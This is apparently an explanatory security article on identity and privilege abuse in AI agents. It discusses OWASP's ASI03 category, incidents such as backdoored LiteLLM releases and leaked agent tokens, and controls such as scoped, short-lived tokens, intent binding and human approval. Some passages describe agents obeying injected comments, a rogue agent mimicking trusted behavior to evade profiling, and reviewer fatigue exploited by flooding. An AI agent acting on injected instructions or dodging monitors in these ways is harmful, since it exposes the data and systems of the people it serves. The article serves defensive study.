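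Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building AI systems, is the clearest match. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that researchers found an agent with excessive default permissions could access sensitive data, extract credentials and move into other cloud resources. The case combines excessive privilege (T3) with credential theft (T9). Google updated its documentation and issued guidance in response, according to the OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026). That title and Claw Times's description both use "exploited", which makes a research finding sound like an attack on customers.

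The leak at Meta is harder to classify because Claw Times attributes it to "a privilege or configuration failure" in an internal agent. If the agent had more access than anyone intended, the case fits ASI03 even without an attacker, but a configuration failure could also be unrelated to identity.

The attack on LiteLLM, software that connects agent frameworks to language models, used a stolen credential. According to Help Net Security, an autonomous attack bot obtained the token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new versions. It then released two backdoored versions under the project's real name. They were available for three hours in March 2026 and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. A breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI labs, was linked to these versions, and Meta paused its work with Mercor.

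As with Drift, the service accepted a genuine token from the wrong holder. But this token belonged to a software project's release process, not to an agent, so supply chain compromise describes the case better. The attacker's use of an autonomous bot doesn't change that, because ASI03 concerns the identity being abused, not the kind of attacker.

OWASP concluded from the quarter's eight selected cases that attackers and system failures were "increasingly targeting agent identities", along with supply chains and the software that coordinates agents. Those cases can't establish a trend, particularly as OWASP says the roundup isn't exhaustive. For the second-quarter edition, OWASP selected six cases and warned about "delegated access", which is central to ASI03. That edition, like the third-quarter one, combines incidents with technical disclosures.

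Help Net Security reports that OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, version 2.01 (June 2026), lists vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of agentic risk, while the previous year's edition cataloged plausible threats. It also reports that the five projects with the most advisories have 118 between them, including 57 for the workflow tool n8n and 22 for Claude Code. These figures count advisories by project, not by entry in the Agentic Top 10, so they don't separate flaws in identity and privilege from other kinds. An advisory records a reported flaw, which may never have harmed anyone.

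## Scoped and short-lived credentials and the other recommended controls

OWASP's advice on these attacks is in two of the taxonomy's six playbooks and in the mitigations under ASI03. Most of it is meant to limit what a credential permits or how long it works.

### OWASP's recommendations

Playbook 4 covers authentication, identity and privilege. To prevent attacks, OWASP recommends that companies:

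- verify each agent's identity cryptographically, in both directions when two agents communicate
- base an agent's permissions on its role, or on attributes such as the task and the sensitivity of the data
- issue credentials that expire after a short time, and make long-running sessions authenticate again
- block delegation between agents except in workflows that someone has approved in advance
- require multi-factor authentication for high-privilege agent accounts.

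The playbook also recommends making elevated permissions expire automatically and monitoring failed logins, unexpected role changes and actions outside an agent's normal scope. A person or a second agent should validate high-risk changes to authentication. Playbook 3, on tools, adds just-in-time access, which lets an agent use a tool only when a task requires it and revokes access immediately afterwards.

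ASI03's measures are more specific. In *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents*, the developer Velida quotes each one and applies it to his own application. They start with "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task" and isolated sessions, whose memory the system wipes between tasks. With per-action authorization, a central policy engine rechecks permission at each privileged step. A person approves high-privilege or irreversible actions. Intent binding ties a token to a signed purpose, and the service refuses the token for anything else.

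ASI03 also recommends using platforms such as Microsoft Entra to manage agents' identities, and monitoring for agents that gain permissions indirectly through delegation. Neither the playbooks nor the passages Velida quotes define "short", so a company could follow the advice with tokens that last five minutes or a day.

### One token, field by field

A token that follows ASI03 would help with the employee who may read only region 3 of the customer database. When she asks the agent how many customers her region has, the company's authorization server, which issues tokens, could give the agent this one:

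| Field | Value | Request the database can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| User | The employee | One made for a colleague |
| Agent | The sales agent | One from another agent |
| Resource | Customer records for region 3 | One for the other nine regions |
| Permitted action | Read | One to change or delete a record |
| Purpose | Count customers for a quarterly report | One to export names and addresses |
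| Expiry | 10:05, five minutes after issue | One at 10:06 |

The authorization server signs the token, so the agent can't alter the employee's name or any other field without invalidating the signature.

The token's agent field offers little protection if anyone who holds the token can use it. ASI03 suggests certificates that let the agent and the service prove their identities to each other. If the database also requires proof that the sender has the agent's private key, a copied token is useless without that key.

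The same measure could prevent an attack that Sotiropoulos gives as an example of ASI03. A coding agent's powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff, and an attacker gets the second agent to delete a private repository or make it public. If GitHub also required the first agent's key, the second agent couldn't use the token.

Purpose is the hardest field to enforce because the database receives a query without the reason for it. Some proposed standards therefore define purpose very narrowly. One Internet-Draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, defines intent as a particular tool, a digest (short fingerprint) of its parameters and a target resource, so a query with different parameters would not match. IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2026), also a draft, ties an "intent token" to a fingerprint of the agent's system prompt, tools and model parameters.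 This would reveal a change to the agent's configuration but not an injected instruction, which arrives in the data the agent reads.

How well intent binding works also depends on when the system sets the intent. If the agent reads an attacker's comment, chooses its query and then requests a token, the token will match the attacker's query. Setting the parameters before the agent reads the comment avoids this, but it doesn't suit an agent that works out its steps as it goes.

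### What expiry does and doesn't limit

An attacker can use a stolen token only until it expires, so a five-minute lifetime limits misuse far more than a 90-day one. The difference matters most when attackers find a token in storage, as in OWASP's scenario of an agent's token in a misconfigured cloud bucket, because a five-minute token would almost certainly have expired before they found it.

The damage doesn't fall in the same proportion, and narrow scope does more than expiry to limit a fast theft. Suppose a thief can copy 1,000 customer records a minute. With a token for all ten regions, the thief can copy 5,000 records if the token lasts five minutes. If it lasts 90 days, the thief can copy all 20,000 in 20 minutes and keep copying new records for three months. With a token for region 3 only, the thief can copy all 2,000 existing records in two minutes under either lifetime.

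A short token lifetime also gives little protection if the thief has the credential that renews the token. The attackers who breached Drift stole refresh tokens, so shorter-lived access tokens alone would not have kept them out. Someone who controls the server where an agent runs can also keep requesting new tokens until the company cuts off that server.

Expiry doesn't help when the agent follows an attacker's instructions while its token is still valid. The sales agent might receive its token at 10:00, read an injected comment at 10:01 and follow it at 10:02. The token is still valid, and the right agent is using it. If the task took longer, the authorization server would issue another token. Only the scope limits the harm here. The agent can read only region 3, and it can't send the records to a stranger unless it also has access to email or another way to send data out.

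For tool misuse (ASI02), the Agentic Top 10 similarly recommends credentials that "expire immediately after use", according to Descope, which sells identity software. Immediate expiry prevents later reuse, but in tool misuse the harm occurs during the permitted use.

### Matching controls to attacks

The other controls have similar limits. OWASP links its playbooks to threats but doesn't list what each control misses, so the limits given below are inferences from its scenarios and the cases above.

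| Control | Attack it can stop | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verified agent identity | An impostor without the agent's key | A genuine agent that obeys injected text |
| Narrow scope | An employee's request for other regions' records | Misuse of data and actions within the scope |
| Short expiry | Use of a token found weeks later | Theft or injection within minutes |
| Just-in-time tool access | Use of leftover administrator rights | Injection during a task that needs the tool |
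| Isolated sessions | Reuse of a colleague's stored token | An attack within one session |
| Per-action authorization | Execution of a queued order after the limit drops | A harmful action that the rules still allow |
| Intent binding | A query outside the approved purpose | An intent that the attacker influenced |
| Human approval | A risky action that the approver recognizes | A risky action that looks routine |
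| Limits on delegation | A worker agent receiving its manager's full access | Excess access within an approved workflow |

Three of OWASP's recommendations need particular caution. The first is behavioral profiling, in which a second model looks for deviations from an agent's usual activity. OWASP recommends it against identity spoofing, but the rogue agent in OWASP's mimicry scenario succeeds by copying a trusted agent's behavior. Profiling would work better against a thief who uses an agent's token at odd hours or to access data the agent doesn't normally use.

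False alarms also limit profiling. If a company's agents make 10,000 legitimate requests a day and the profiler wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have to examine 100 false alerts a day to find any real attack. Profiling is therefore better for finding leads to investigate than for deciding who gets access.

Multi-factor authentication works poorly for software. A person might log in with a password and a code from a phone, which a thief would have to steal separately. An agent that logs in unattended needs access to both factors, often on the same server, so an intruder on that server could take both. Multi-factor authentication also didn't stop the Drift attackers, since they never had to log in. A private key that never leaves secure hardware would protect an agent better. A company could also have a person confirm each high-privilege session, but that is a form of human approval.

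Human approval can work, since AppOmni's attacks on ServiceNow succeeded only when tools ran without it. But people stop reading requests when they receive too many. Attackers can exploit this by flooding reviewers with tasks and creating false time pressure, which OWASP lists as a separate threat (T10). Reviewing 400 requests a day at 30 seconds each would take 200 minutes. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a vendor's commentary, recommends requiring approval only for rare, high-impact steps, not for every tool call. OWASP's Playbook 5 similarly recommends automating low-risk approvals and limiting the number of requests.

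Even a careful approver may see a misleading description of the action. IETF's *OASNT* (2026), another draft, points out that systems usually record approval as a flag in a database, which can't show what the person read. The draft proposes that secure hardware on the approver's device sign digests of both the action and the text describing it. An investigator could then check what the system displayed, though not whether the approver understood it.

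Every control misses something, so companies need several that fail for different reasons. Certificates, multi-factor authentication and short expiry all help establish that a credential is genuine and current, so none of them stops an injected instruction to a real agent. A company would gain more by combining one of them with controls that don't depend on the model recognizing the attack, such as a token for region 3 only, a 50-record limit in the database and approval for email to outside addresses.

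### Delegation in OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Companies can already express much of the example token in OAuth, the standard by which one application gets limited access to another. Its extension for token exchange, RFC 8693 (2020), works in three steps:

1. The agent sends the authorization server the employee's token and a token of its own.
2. It states which service it wants to use and which permissions it needs.
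3. If company policy allows the request, the server returns a new token with the employee as its subject and the agent as its actor.

The database can then check both parties and record both in its log, which closes much of the attribution gap. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the employee, so the gap remains. Token exchange doesn't guarantee narrow access, because the server's policy determines the scope. Revoking the employee's original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens already issued in exchange for it, which is another reason to keep those tokens short-lived.

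Access is harder to control when agents act through other agents. A token can list the earlier agents in a chain, but RFC 8693 tells services to treat that list as informational and base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. In a hypothetical case from Snyk, a data scientist used a low-privilege agent to get a cloud role from a high-privilege one. A token with the data scientist as its subject would have let the cloud service check his permissions. But the high-privilege agent used credentials left over from another job, so the service would not have received his identity.

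WorkOS, which sells login software, says NIST regards such chains as an open question. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may also act for several people within one task. The agent would then need a separate token for each person and a way to keep their data apart.

The Model Context Protocol bases its authorization rules on OAuth. Since June 2025, the agent's software has had to specify which tool server a token is for, and the server has had to reject tokens issued for any other service. A tool server that calls a database can't forward the token it received and must get a separate one. A November 2025 revision added a way to start with few permissions and request more when a call needs them, which resembles OWASP's just-in-time access.

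These rules prevent a token for one tool server from working at another, but the server can still log in to the database as an administrator, in which case the narrow token protects only the connection to the tool server. Authorization is also optional in the protocol, and tool servers that run on the user's machine generally take their credentials from that machine's settings.

### NIST's work on agent identity

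Experts disagree about whether these standards are enough. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls OAuth and similar protocols "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of interacting agents. In an August 2026 post, NIST wrote that existing delegation methods suit many uses of agents, and that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. The two positions are partly compatible, since token exchange works well when one agent acts for one employee but poorly across a long chain of agents.

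NIST is still working out what guidance on agents to produce. In February 2026, its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether an agent's identity details should last only for one task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

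That listing describes a demonstration project as planned. In November 2026, however, NCCoE's own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), still included a request for comments on whether a demonstration or some other product would be best. The center had published a summary of the responses and an online resource hub. NIST had also published the second post in its series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

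NIST is further along with its guidance on tokens in general, and in September it published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). These steps are mainly relevant to the theft of an agent's token (T9).

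### Applying ASI03 to one application

Practice may lag well behind the guidance. In a March submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, wrote that current practices "frequently violate foundational security principles". Velida's account is useful because he followed ASI03 measure by measure and reported what he hadn't done.

Velida's application, Biotrackr, is a side project with an agent that answers questions about health data such as sleep and weight. If the agent shared the application's identity, anyone who compromised the agent could also reach the application's stored secrets, logs and settings. He therefore gave the agent a separate identity in Microsoft Entra, with access to a single database account for chat history. The agent uses no long-lived secret to log in to that database, because Azure renews the credentials automatically, typically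 every 24 hours. All twelve of the agent's tools only read data, so he saw no need for human approval.

Velida lists three kinds of binding that he had not implemented:

- **Purpose:** A valid token permits any operation in the agent's database role. The agent has no tool for deleting chat history, but a thief with its token might be able to delete it directly.
- **Session:** The same token could work across conversations, and the agent has the same permissions in all of them. A shared cache could also show one user's data to another if the application had several users.
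- **Duration:** The tokens expire, but the role behind them is permanent until someone removes it. Nothing revokes the agent's access when it is idle.

The per-action check is also weaker than ASI03 requires. A gateway authenticates every tool call, but Velida acknowledges that the gateway doesn't check whether the call fits the user's question. An injected instruction to fetch a year of sleep records would pass even if the user had asked only about last night.

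He writes that disabling the agent's identity immediately invalidates all its tokens. But the gateway rule he gives checks a token's signature, issuer and intended recipient, and disabling the identity changes none of these. A token already issued would probably keep working at the gateway until it expired.

These gaps pose little risk in an application with one user, one agent and read-only tools, but Velida says they become critical when agents delegate to one another. He suggests adding the session and intended operation to each token so that the gateway can compare them with the request. He was waiting for Microsoft to offer time-limited roles for non-human identities.
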